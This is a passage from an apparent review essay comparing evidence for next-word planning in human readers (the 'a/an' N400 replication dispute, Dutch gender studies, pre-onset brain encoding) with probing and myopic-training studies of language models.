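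DeLong and colleagues had also not reported their baseline correction, which subtracts the average voltage in the 500 milliseconds before each word from the voltage after it, so that earlier drifts do not count as a response. When Nieuwland and colleagues applied the same correction, their estimate for the article fell from 0.29 to 0.14 microvolts, with an interval from -0.25 to 0.53. The ten-bin method still gave no significant effect in the expected direction. DeLong and colleagues suggested that the British readers had understood the sentences poorly, but accounting for their comprehension scores made no real difference.

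The next step was to apply the better analysis to the 2005 data. Nieuwland (2018) writes in *One team's struggle to publish a replication attempt, part 3* that his group and others asked for the data without success. When he submitted the replication to *Nature Neuroscience*, which had published the original study, the journal asked DeLong and colleagues to respond. By his account, they found a significant effect at the article when they combined the 2005 data with two related data sets, but not in the 2005 data alone. The journal rejected the replication, and *eLife* published it. This is one side's account of a confidential review, but the original authors later published a similar finding about their data.

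### A different scale for cloze probability

Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger argued that the replication had measured predictability on the wrong scale. In their view, the N400 at the article should reflect how much the article changes a reader's expectations about the meaning of the noun, and the logarithm of cloze probability approximates this change better than the probability itself. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1% to 10% is as large as the step from 10% to 100%. They reanalyzed the 2018 data in several ways and found a small but significant effect at the article in one analysis that used the logarithm (p = 0.015).

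Nieuwland and colleagues raise several objections to using the logarithm. It also strengthened the false effect before the article, to p = 0.058, and the article effect was not significant with the original study's baseline. The logarithm gives great weight to articles that nobody produced in the cloze survey, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. With 44 people in the survey, the lowest possible score above zero is 2.3%, so an article with a true probability of 1% and one with 0.01% will both usually score zero, even though they are very far apart on a logarithmic scale. Without the zero scores, the article effect ran in the wrong direction.

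Yan and colleagues had a theoretical reason for using the logarithm, but they applied it after the data were public. The dispute already involves three baselines (none, 100 or 500 milliseconds), two time windows (starting at 200 or 300 milliseconds) and three treatments of cloze probability (as a percentage, as a logarithm, or split into high and low), which makes 18 possible analyses. If there were no effect and the 18 results were independent, at least one would be significant about 60% of the time. The analyses overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A result of p = 0.015 from one of them is a reason to test the logarithm on new readers, but it does not settle the matter by itself.

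### The original laboratory's reanalysis

In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) reexamined the question using the 2005 data and two later experiments from the same laboratory. Together, these included 88 readers and about 12,000 usable responses to articles. The later experiments used more sentences, which filled gaps in the range of cloze probabilities.

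Instead of averaging over a time window chosen in advance, they fitted mixed-effects models at every electrode and every 8 milliseconds, from 1.5 seconds before the article to 1.5 seconds after it. At each point they compared a model that included the article's cloze probability with one that left it out. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each additional parameter:

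$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2K,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and $K$ is the number of parameters. A lower value is better. If cloze probability were irrelevant, leaving it out should make little difference, so they looked for places where leaving it out made the AIC worse by more than 4.

Urbach and colleagues found such places mainly at the back of the head, from about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the article. Their data showed no systematic difference before the article, unlike the British data, which drifted. The timing, location and direction all matched an N400. They concluded that there is a small effect at the article, which can reasonably count as evidence that readers predict word forms.

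They also agreed with much of the criticism, accepting that the 2005 correlation could be a statistical accident and that any effect is relatively small. When they analyzed the 2005 experiment separately, the model comparison showed no clear evidence of a response to the article. The evidence for a response came from the pooled data, and mostly from the later experiments.

The two groups' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Urbach and colleagues report the effect per standard deviation of cloze probability, so dividing it by that standard deviation (0.389) puts it on the same scale as the replication. The table gives Urbach and colleagues' values for the top of the head, while Nieuwland and colleagues averaged six electrodes over the central and rear scalp.

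| Data and analysis | Readers | Change at the article from 0 to 100% cloze, in microvolts |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong and colleagues, estimated from the graph | 32 | about 1.25 |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, preregistered | 334 | 0.29 (-0.08 to 0.67) |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, 500-millisecond baseline | 334 | 0.14 (-0.25 to 0.53) |
| Urbach and colleagues, 200–500 milliseconds | 88 | about 0.36 |
| Urbach and colleagues, 300–500 milliseconds | 88 | about 0.57 |

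In the time window that both groups used, 200 to 500 milliseconds, the original laboratory's estimate of 0.36 microvolts is close to the 0.29 from Britain and far below the 1.25 from 2005. Urbach and colleagues argue that this window dilutes the effect because it starts too early, but they accept that Nieuwland and colleagues had good reason to copy it for a direct replication.

The main weakness of the reanalysis is that the researchers already knew the results of the three experiments. They call the work exploratory and avoid significance tests for that reason. They chose experiments in which young adults read two words per second, to match the original and the replication. This left out their own studies with faster presentation and with older readers, which had not found the effect. The choice is reasonable, but it means that 0.57 microvolts could be too high. A preregistered experiment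 with its analysis limited to the back of the head from 300 to 500 milliseconds would be a fairer test.

### How researchers judge the effect now

Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, thought that failed replications and inconsistent results had cast doubt on how robust pre-activation is. They ran a new experiment in German, where the form of an article can depend on the gender of the coming noun, and combined it with publicly available data from earlier studies in a Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis. This kind of analysis assumes that the true effect varies somewhat between studies and estimates the average. The German experiment is only indirect evidence about "a" and "an", because a reader could anticipate a noun's gender without anticipating its sound.

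Recent reviews give the article effect different weight. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, advise caution about the 2005 finding because later studies failed to reproduce it, though they cite Urbach and colleagues as an exception. They still consider prediction an important but flexible part of understanding language. Copeland and Payne (2026), in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding*, list N400 effects at articles before predictable words among the evidence that brain responses are smaller when a word is expected. In their view, researchers have largely stopped asking whether people predict and now ask when, why and how.

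## If the human article effect is real, what would it show?

If a new preregistered experiment confirmed a small N400 effect at the article, near the 0.3 microvolts that the data from both groups suggest, it would show that readers process "a" and "an" differently depending on the sentence so far. It would not show whether they had predicted the noun with its first sound, the article itself, or both.

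### What an unexpected article rules out

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which usually isn't a noun. Nieuwland and colleagues cite counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and the British National Corpus, in which a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33% of the time. A reader who expects "kite" and sees "an" can still expect "kite" to come later, as in "an old kite".

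How much "an" should lower the expectation of "kite" depends on how often other words come in between. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a reader thinks the noun will be "kite" with probability 0.90 and "airplane" with probability 0.10. If nouns always came directly after the article, "an" would reduce "kite" to zero. Now suppose that the noun comes directly after the article a third of the time, and that otherwise the word in between starts with a vowel sound one time in five, whichever noun is coming. The probability of "an" is then 2/3 × 1/5, or about 0.133, if the noun is "kite", and 1/3 + 0.133, or about 0.467, if it is "airplane". By Bayes' rule,

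$$P(\text{kite} \mid \text{an}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.133}{0.90 \times 0.133 + 0.10 \times 0.467} \approx 0.72.$$

The "wrong" article has removed only a fifth of the reader's confidence in "kite".

Nieuwland and colleagues describe two kinds of reader who would predict the noun and still show no N400 effect at the article. One expects "kite" soon but not in a particular position, because predictions about exact positions would fail too often to be useful. The other expects "kite" next, sees "an", and then expects "kite" one word later, with the same meaning. Since the N400 mostly reflects access to meaning, neither reader should show a larger N400 at "an". The failure to replicate the 2005 result is therefore weak evidence against noun prediction, as Nieuwland and colleagues say.

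A positive result would also be ambiguous. Someone who has often read "fly a" could expect "a" after "fly", and so find "an" surprising, without having "kite" in mind.

Laboratory reading also differs from ordinary reading. In these experiments a noun always came straight after the article, which made the article more informative than it normally is. The slow presentation may also have made prediction easier, and people reading a page often skip articles. But a long story or a conversation may give people more to predict from than a single sentence does.

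### Articles and adjectives that depend on the noun

Grammatical gender allows a better test. The Spanish article "el" indicates a masculine noun even if other words come before the noun, so a reader expecting a feminine noun cannot keep that prediction by assuming an adjective comes next. One Spanish experiment varied the gender of the article before "basket", a feminine noun in Spanish, in a sentence about Little Red Riding Hood carrying food to her grandmother. Readers' brain responses differed when the article did not match the noun's gender.

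Van Berkum, Brown and colleagues (2005), in *Anticipating Upcoming Words in Discourse*, used Dutch adjectives. After "een" ("a"), a Dutch adjective ends in "-e" before a common-gender noun and has no ending before a neuter noun, as in "een grote boekenkast" (a big bookcase) and "een groot schilderij" (a big painting). People have to learn each noun's gender because neither its meaning nor its sound reveals it. A response to the wrong ending would therefore suggest that the listener had a specific noun in mind, not just a general idea of what was coming.

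In the experiment, 24 people listened to 74 two-sentence stories. In one, a burglar easily finds the family safe, which is of course behind a big ___. When other people completed the stories in writing, an average of 86% chose the same noun, here "painting". Only 6% chose it when they saw the second sentence alone. The recordings continued with an adjective whose ending either agreed with the expected noun or didn't. At least one more word followed, and then a noun that agreed with the adjective, so nobody heard a grammatical mistake.

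An adjective ending that didn't match the expected noun made the voltage more positive by 0.54 to 0.78 microvolts over three of the four quarters of the scalp. The change came between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the two forms of the adjective began to differ. The noun started about 700 milliseconds after that point on average, too late to have caused it. The effect disappeared in a second experiment, where people heard only the final sentences. In a third, people who read the stories at their own pace slowed down before the noun, but only at the second adjective.

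But the shift was in the opposite direction from an N400, and the researchers chose the time window after looking at the averaged recordings, which makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. Later experiments with the same kind of adjective found negative shifts instead, at 300 to 600 milliseconds for spoken sentences and 900 to 1,200 milliseconds for written ones.

Nieuwland, Arkhipova and Rodríguez-Gómez (2020), in *Anticipating words during spoken discourse comprehension*, repeated the first experiment with 187 listeners and 150 new stories. The expected nouns were even more predictable than in the first experiment, with an average cloze probability of 93%, and the researchers fixed their time windows in advance. In the first experiment's time window, an unsuitable ending changed the voltage by between -0.12 and -0.18 microvolts, depending on the part of the scalp, which is at most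 a quarter of the original effect and in the opposite direction. The data were 13 to 23 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about the original size. They were much weaker evidence on whether a very small effect exists, and the researchers took the consistently negative direction as some support for prediction. The nouns themselves produced a clear effect of about 1.5 to 1.7 microvolts.

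So gender does not guarantee a robust result. One reason may be that Dutch adjective endings are a less reliable clue than they seem. A listener who expects "tafel" (table) and hears an adjective without "-e" may still hear a word for a table next, because the diminutive "tafeltje" (little table) is neuter. The listener must also notice the presence or absence of one short sound at the end of an adjective that was itself unexpected.

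Dutch definite articles have given clearer results. Dutch uses "de" for "the" before common-gender nouns and "het" before neuter ones, but "een" ("a") before both. In *Definitely saw it coming?*, Fleur, Flecken and colleagues used this difference to test whether readers predict the article or only the noun. Some of their stories led readers to expect "the church" and others "a church". Every story then continued with either "de", which matches "kerk" (church), or "het", which matches "gebedshuis" (house of worship). In the "a church" stories, a reader who had predicted the exact article would have expected "een", so both "de" and "het" would be wrong and the gender should make little difference. A reader who had predicted only the noun could use the gender to revise that prediction in both kinds of story.

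Fleur and colleagues ran the experiment with 48 readers and again with 80, and found evidence for both accounts. At the very back of the head, the second experiment supported prediction of the article itself. Elsewhere, the article's gender mattered even when readers had been expecting "een", so they seem to have used gender to revise their expectation of the noun. In exploratory analyses, initially unlikely nouns also produced a smaller N400 if the article had made them more likely. These findings are better evidence that people anticipate particular nouns than any from the "a/an" experiments. They also show that a response to an article can partly reflect a prediction of the article itself.

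A noun's gender carries no information about its sound, however. The closest evidence about form comes from an experiment on German Sign Language, which Bornkessel-Schlesewsky and Schlesewsky (2019) describe in *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials*. A signer's hand begins to change shape about 300 milliseconds before the next sign starts, and viewers showed a larger N400 when this change didn't match the sign they expected. Bornkessel-Schlesewsky and Schlesewsky take this as strong support for pre-activation of form. A less demanding explanation is that viewers may have started to recognize an unexpected sign early, because the moving hand reveals something about the sign that is coming.

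### Effects at the noun and looks at pictures

The effects at the noun are much larger, but they could reflect either anticipation or how easily the noun fits the context once it appears. Cleverer comparisons between nouns have not fully separated these explanations. In one experiment, people read that Rosaline had announced "Checkmate" and was getting really good at something. The N400 was smallest for "chess", larger for "monopoly" and largest for "football". Nobody expected "monopoly", so its smaller N400 compared with "football" could mean that readers had already activated features of chess, such as being a board game. But a reader with no expectations might also find it easier to fit a board game than a sport into a scene with a checkmate in it. Van Berkum and colleagues raise this objection and conclude that a test before the noun is stronger.

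Evidence from eye movements in reading has the same weakness. Wong and colleagues report that people skip predictable words more often and look at them for less time. But readers can often make out the beginning of the next word before looking straight at it, so they may skip a word without having anticipated it.

Listeners' eye movements can at least provide evidence of what they expect before they hear the noun. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people looked at a scene with a boy, a cake and several other objects while they listened to "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". They looked toward the cake sooner after "eat", before they had heard the word "cake", so the verb had affected what they expected.

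The picture could also explain the result, because the cake was the only edible thing in view and a listener could find it by combining "eat" with what was visible. Nieuwland and colleagues add that seeing the cake may activate the word, in which case the verb only reactivates it. The experiment shows that people quickly use a verb to choose among objects in front of them, but not that they would have come up with "cake" on their own, as a reader has to with "kite".

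### Why speaking is the closer comparison

A language model is in a position like a reader's only while it processes a prompt. Studying readers' expectations about the article took hundreds of volunteers, but a researcher can check a model's by printing its probabilities for "a" and "an" after "the boy went outside to fly". If those probabilities differ between contexts in the right way, the model has a graded expectation about the article. That shows only that its output is sensitive to what is likely to come next, which is the weakest of the four claims about planning. Even a well-established effect in human readers would therefore be little evidence about whether a model has selected a noun.

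Speaking is more like what the model does when it writes, but Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, point out that speakers begin with a message, whose parts have no fixed order, and turn it into a sequence of words. Speakers may have access to later words that they have planned but not yet said, and they need not plan words in the order they say them.

A speaker's article is better evidence of preparation than a model's because the speaker has a message to convey. Someone who wants to say that her sister is an accountant can't say "an" and then choose any noun that fits the article, since the noun has to describe her sister. To get the article right, she needs the first sound of "accountant" (or of any adjective she puts before it) by the time she says "an". The planning experiments are meant to test whether a model has anything comparable to her message.

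Slips of the tongue show some of this preparation. In an example from the linguist Victoria Fromkin's collection, a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon". The "m" came from "marathon", two words after the article, so the speaker must have had it ready before saying "eating". If the speaker had already fixed the article to suit the intended phrase, the result would have been "an meeting arathon". Instead the article matched the sound that came next, which suggests that the speaker chose between "a" and "an" late, after the "m" had moved. Even when a speaker has a definite plan, then, the article follows the next sound rather than the plan as a whole.

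*A Review on Grammatical Gender Agreement in Speech Production* describes experiments in which Dutch speakers named colored pictures while ignoring a word printed on top. They started speaking sooner if the printed word had the same gender as the noun they needed. For a picture of a book ("boek", neuter), "dak" (roof, also neuter) slowed them less than "tafel" (table, common gender). This also happened when they said whole phrases such as "het groene boek" (the green book), where the noun comes third. A speaker needs the gender of "boek" to choose "het" over "de", so some information about the third word must be available before the first is spoken. That information need not include the noun's sound. The picture had also already determined which noun to say, and the models that Kim and Lee gave a Chinese sentence to translate were in a similar position.

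Upadhye and Futrell studied natural speech, where nobody hands the speaker a noun. Earlier research had found that people pronounce a word more briefly when the words after it make it predictable. That measure ignores the words before it, which may already have made the word predictable. After "I went to the post office to", for instance, we expect "send" whether or not "packages through the mail" follows. Upadhye and Futrell therefore measure how much the later words add:

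$$\log \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words, later words})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words})}.$$

The value is small for "send" in the post office sentence. It is larger in "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", where the words before "send" give little hint of it but the words after strongly suggest it. Speakers shortened words with higher values, so the earlier finding also holds for the predictability that only the later words add.

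In a second study, Upadhye and Futrell looked at errors in which a speaker said one word in place of another. The wrong word tended to be likely given the words before it but unlikely given the words after it. We might expect this if speakers sometimes say a readily available word by mistake, while the rest of the sentence still follows their original message.

Neither result shows how far ahead a speaker has chosen exact words. The formula is symmetric, so "send" makes "through the mail" more likely by the same factor as "through the mail" makes "send" more likely. A speaker's intended message could also lead to both before the speaker has put "through the mail" into words. Researchers disagree about what causes the shortening. Some think speakers hurry through a word to start preparing the next one, and others think predictable words are easier to retrieve.

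The symmetry matters even more for text from a model, because a left-to-right sampler with no plan would reproduce the association between "send" and "through the mail", just as it would match "an" with "accountant". The duration of a spoken word is a second source of evidence, separate from word choice. A standard language model runs the same sequence of layers for every token, so it has no direct equivalent of a hurried word, and researchers have to look at its hidden states instead.

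The table compares the main confounds in the human experiments with their counterparts in models.

| Confound | Form in humans | Counterpart in models |
|---|---|---|
| The article depends only on the next word | A reader who sees "an" can still expect "kite" after an adjective | Yes: a model heading for "bookkeeper" can write "an experienced bookkeeper" |
| The article is predictable in its own right | A reader may expect "a" after "fly" without expecting "kite" | Yes: a model can learn the odds of "an" from the wording of the prompt |
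| The noun adapts to the article | Absent in reading experiments, and limited in speech by the speaker's message | Yes, whenever the model writes both |
| Ease of integration | A smaller N400 at the noun may arise only after the reader sees it | Only for hidden states at or after the noun, since earlier ones cannot draw on it |
| Candidates already in view | A picture of a cake may activate "cake" | Yes, if the prompt contains the later word, a translation of it or a hint |
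| Noisy measurements | Small effects need hundreds of people, and results depend on the time window | Mostly absent for probabilities, which researchers can read directly, though results still vary between prompts |

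## If future words can be decoded from brains or models, are they being used?

A future word can be decoded, or worked out, from a brain recording or a model's hidden state without the brain or model using it, because earlier words carry information about later ones. Someone who hears "Sherlock" can guess "Holmes". So a recording that reveals only that a listener has just heard "Sherlock" also reveals something about the next word, even if the listener's brain predicts nothing. The same is true of a language model's hidden state at "Sherlock".

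Researchers in both fields have argued in similar ways over whether the brain or the model does anything with such information.

### Brain signals before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and nobody asked them to predict anything. The researchers represented each word by a GloVe vector, a list of 50 numbers based on which words tend to appear near it in ordinary text. They fitted a linear regression for each electrode at many moments before and after a word began, to estimate the brain signal from the word's vector, and tested it on words left out of the fitting. This is called an encoding model because it predicts the brain signal from the word, whereas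 a decoder predicts the word from the brain signal. Either can show only that the word and the signal share information.

The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began. It was already better than chance 800 milliseconds before the word began, a little more than two words earlier at the podcast's average pace.

Goldstein and colleagues knew that neighboring words might explain this. They replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, so that related words such as "pine" and "tree" no longer had similar vectors, and they removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The signal before the word remained. The vectors of the previous and coming words together also fitted the signal better than the previous word's vector alone. But a linear regression cannot capture a word's full effect on the brain from 50 random numbers. Adding the coming word's vector may therefore improve the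 fit just because that word tends to follow the previous one.

The most interesting test by Goldstein and colleagues used wrong guesses by the language model GPT-2. After "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2 gives "ocean" the highest probability, but the speaker says "rainforest". In cases like this, the patients' brain signal matched the vector of GPT-2's guess before the word was spoken and the vector of the actual word afterwards. But GPT-2 computed its guess from the words the patients had just heard. The vector for "ocean" therefore carries information about those words, and it could fit the brain's response to them whether or not any patient expected "ocean". For this reason, the result does not separate prediction from comprehension, although Goldstein and colleagues write that it "unequivocally disentangles" the two.

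### The same result in systems that predict nothing

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, set out the neighboring-words objection and tested it. In the simplest case, we can describe each word and each brain response by a single number. Let $x_0$ be the coming word, $x_{-1}$ the word before it and $y_{-1}$ the brain's response to that earlier word. If the brain responds only to the word it is hearing and all the relationships are linear, then

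$$\text{corr}(x_0, y_{-1}) = \text{corr}(x_0, x_{-1}) \times \text{corr}(x_{-1}, y_{-1}).$$

As an invented example, if neighboring words correlate at 0.4 and each word correlates at 0.3 with the brain's response to it, the next word correlates at 0.12 with the brain's response to the current word. A regression can find this correlation even though the brain has predicted nothing.

To see whether real speech contains enough of these relationships, Schönmann and colleagues ran the analysis on things that cannot predict, including the sound of the speech. They described the sound of each word by its strength in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness, and used the vector of the coming word to estimate the sounds before it. The estimates were better than chance. They were also better before predictable words, a pattern that researchers had taken as a second sign that the brain predicts.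 Earlier words carry more information about a predictable word, so we would expect that word to carry more information about them too. Both effects also appeared when the researchers replaced the brain signals with the vectors of the words being spoken, and when they used the podcast from the 2022 study.

Removing repeated word pairs did not eliminate the effect in the speech sounds. Schönmann and colleagues then tried a stronger correction, called residualization. They subtracted from each word's vector everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's vector. The corrected vectors no longer predicted earlier word vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so a regression can learn that the sound of "Sherlock" often comes just before it.

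They also compared two sets of recordings made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In one, three people each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, and both signs of prediction appeared. In the other, 27 people heard computer-generated speech of varying speed, and the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain signals and the speech sounds. We would expect this if the brain signals follow the structure of the speech. But the second set also had less than a tenth as much data per person and a cruder description of the sounds.

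These tests show that prediction isn't needed to explain the signals, but they don't rule out that the brain predicts. Schönmann and colleagues suggest that future studies use the predictability of the speech as a benchmark and count only what the brain signals add to it. Their own MEG recordings did not exceed the benchmark.

### Is the early signal the same as the later one?

If a listener's brain activates "Holmes" in advance, some of the activity that normally follows the word should appear before it. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, looked for this overlap in the Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings. They trained an encoding model on the signal about 300 milliseconds after words began, when the model fitted best, and tested the same model on earlier moments. The model worked only in the last 400 milliseconds or so before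 a word, so most of the early signal had a different pattern from the response to the word itself.

They then removed from the early signal everything that correlated with the later one. The small overlap disappeared, and the rest of the early signal stayed. This shows that researchers can find a strong signal before a word even after ruling out this kind of pre-activation. It does not show that the overlap was an artifact, because the same step would also have removed genuine pre-activation.

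Another test added the next word's vector to a model that already had the current word's vector. The fit did not improve until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. The average gap between words was 230 to 240 milliseconds, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Adding the previous word's vector did improve the fit at the start of the current word, which suggests that the brain keeps a trace of what it has just heard.

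Azizpour and colleagues disagree with Schönmann and colleagues about the source of the early signal. They subtracted the influence of the eight previous words from each vector and the early signal survived, so they concluded that similarity between neighboring words did not cause it. But the same kind of correction failed on speech sounds, where there was certainly no prediction. Azizpour and colleagues accept that they could not remove every regularity of natural speech. Both groups agree that the early signal is poor evidence of pre-activation. A brain could still represent an expected word differently from one it has heard, and the overlap test would miss this.

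### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving something useful behind

*Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that a single hidden state in a language model contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Pal and colleagues did not call this planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) described two possible reasons the information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something for the sake of later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help with later ones as well.

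Training can encourage pre-caching because later positions draw on earlier hidden states through attention. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's parameters as it uses them at position $i$, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use whatever its earlier hidden states contain, but training never shapes those states for later use. If the myopic model does much worse than a normally trained one, the normal model probably relies on pre-caching.

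The first experiment used a task where pre-caching should help. At each position, a small two-layer network received a random number $x$ and a switch. It had to repeat $x$ when the switch was off and output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a network, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the normally trained network had a loss of 0.003. The myopic one had a loss of 1.03, only slightly better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. A linear probe found $\sin(10x)$ in the normal network's hidden states at the position where $x$ arrived. Since $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ are almost uncorrelated, the probe could not have computed the sine from $x$ alone.

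Ordinary text gave a very different result. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic one and 5.33 for one that could not look back at earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which suggests that small models mostly use breadcrumbs from their earlier hidden states. The gap between normal and myopic models grew with size in a second set of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so we can conclude little from the experiment about how much pre-caching a large model does over a page of text.

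The same representation can be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. Suppose a model represents "accountant" at the word "is" and uses that representation to choose "an". The representation helps with the very next token, so it counts as a breadcrumb if it later helps produce the noun. It would also meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, because it leads to the noun and shapes the word before it. Finding that myopic training hurts performance only slightly is therefore weak evidence against the kind of planning that the article experiments test.

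### Paths the model did not take

A planner might also consider options that it ends up rejecting. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for these, and for how far ahead a model's computation reaches. They worried that a probe might learn to compute the answer itself, so they did not train one to predict later tokens. They used separate networks to compress sets of hidden states into a limited number of codes, and measured how much one code reveals about another. This quantity is the mutual information,

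$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero if the two codes are unrelated.

The researchers trained small models on several tasks. In an invented grammar, the hidden states of the prompt shared the most information with the state that produced the first new token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. The information did not fade in the same way in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points and the model had to write a route from start to goal. On short routes, the prompt states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, as might happen if the model worked backward from the goal.

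Each network had two correct routes and a wrong one, the decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, its prompt states shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was 1.45, and the model was right 60% of the time, compared with 92% on short routes.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information does not measure planning directly. A model that counts in twos from a number in the prompt would falsely appear to plan by this measure, just as it does with a probe. A model that traces connections back from the goal would represent both correct routes without comparing them. The researchers also did not change any hidden states to see whether the unused route mattered.

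In *Before the Choice*, Sion tried to isolate the option a model rejects. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, read small mazes described in text and answered A or B. Each answer led down a separate branch with rewards at the end. Sion trained a probe on the model's hidden state just before the answer. The probe had to pick, from six candidates, the second place along the branch the model did not choose. The mazes came in pairs that differed in the unchosen branch, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both mazes. Random guessing would get 1/36 of pairs right, or about 0.028.

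Sion had to abandon an earlier target, the last place on the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot mazes, that place had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by reading a number. For the new target, Sion preregistered the probe and kept the test mazes sealed until a single evaluation. The probe failed that test. It was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer but had no access to hidden states.

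The probe was badly designed. It compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, and it could not reliably identify even places named in the prompt. A simpler probe on the same hidden states read the model's choice between A and B with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the states contained usable information. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the vectors the model forms as it reads each name, the probe found the unchosen place in about 69% of pairs.

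The probe's high accuracy could not show that the hidden state contained anything specific to the unchosen branch. Only two places in each maze were two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a probe that decoded the chosen place could identify the other by elimination. Sion tested this strategy directly, and it was right in 0.818 of pairs, more often than the probe.

Sion repaired the design by giving the unchosen branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the paired maze, the two continuations swapped roles. The model's answer, the candidates and the chosen branch stayed the same. The lines that differed came after the candidates' names in the prompt, so the model's vectors for those names were identical in both mazes. A decoder given only the answer and those vectors would pick the same continuation both times, so it could be right only half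 the time. To do better, a decoder would need information from the hidden state before the answer.

The scoring also had a flaw. Sion had planned to count how often the probe was right in both mazes and treat 25% as chance. But an uninformative probe that happens to give opposite answers in the two mazes will be right in both half the time. The final test therefore scored each maze separately, with 50% as chance.

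On the first attempt, the probe identified a place on the chosen branch 40% of the time, below the 80% that Sion had required as proof that it worked. With more training data and a different layer, it reached 89% and identified the continuation of the chosen branch 76% of the time. Its accuracy for the unchosen branch was 0.521 (p = 0.18). The 0.521 is not comparable with the earlier 0.020, which came from choosing among six candidates twice.

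The repaired experiment found no clear sign of the unchosen continuation, but this isn't evidence that the model lacked it. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is still possible. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of mazes would detect an effect of the observed size only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run one. The probe also examined only one position, and the model could have kept the information at earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it. When the differing lines came before the candidates' names, the same kind of probe reached 0.703. Even a better result would not have shown that the model imagined a path through the maze, since a model can work out the unchosen continuation backward from the reward.

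### What a probe has to beat

Sion's failed test shows why chance is a poor standard. A score of 0.10 would have been more than three times chance but only half of what the text features achieved. A text-only baseline measures how well someone could guess the later word from the prompt alone. The speech sounds in the study by Schönmann and colleagues serve as the same kind of baseline for brain recordings. In the accountant example, the baseline would be a classifier that reads "handles financial records" and guesses the noun. Beating it would still not prove that the model had chosen a noun, since the hidden state may just contain the same information in a more convenient form.

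A probe may also learn the task by itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on these, its accuracy on the real task reflects its own capacity more than the content of the hidden states. Sion used a version of this control, shuffling the target places between groups of mazes. Probes trained on the shuffled targets scored up to 0.020 on the real ones, the same as the main probe.

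Researchers also need to test probes on content that was absent from training. Some of Sion's probes for individual places were right 80% to 93% of the time on the mazes they had learned from, but only 24% to 31% of the time on new groups of mazes, where guessing gives 17%. For nouns and articles, this means keeping some nouns out of training, because a probe that has seen many descriptions of accountants can recognize another such description. Probes on rhyming couplets have the same problem if the same rhyme words appear in training and testing. Brain recordings also need a gap in time between training and test data, because brain activity changes slowly and nearby moments resemble each other. Azizpour and colleagues left such a gap.

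A failed probe needs a positive control, something the probe should find if it works. Without one, Sion might have taken the first attempt at the repaired experiment as evidence about the unchosen branch, when the probe could barely decode the chosen branch.

### Changing what the probe found

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information, which takes an intervention.

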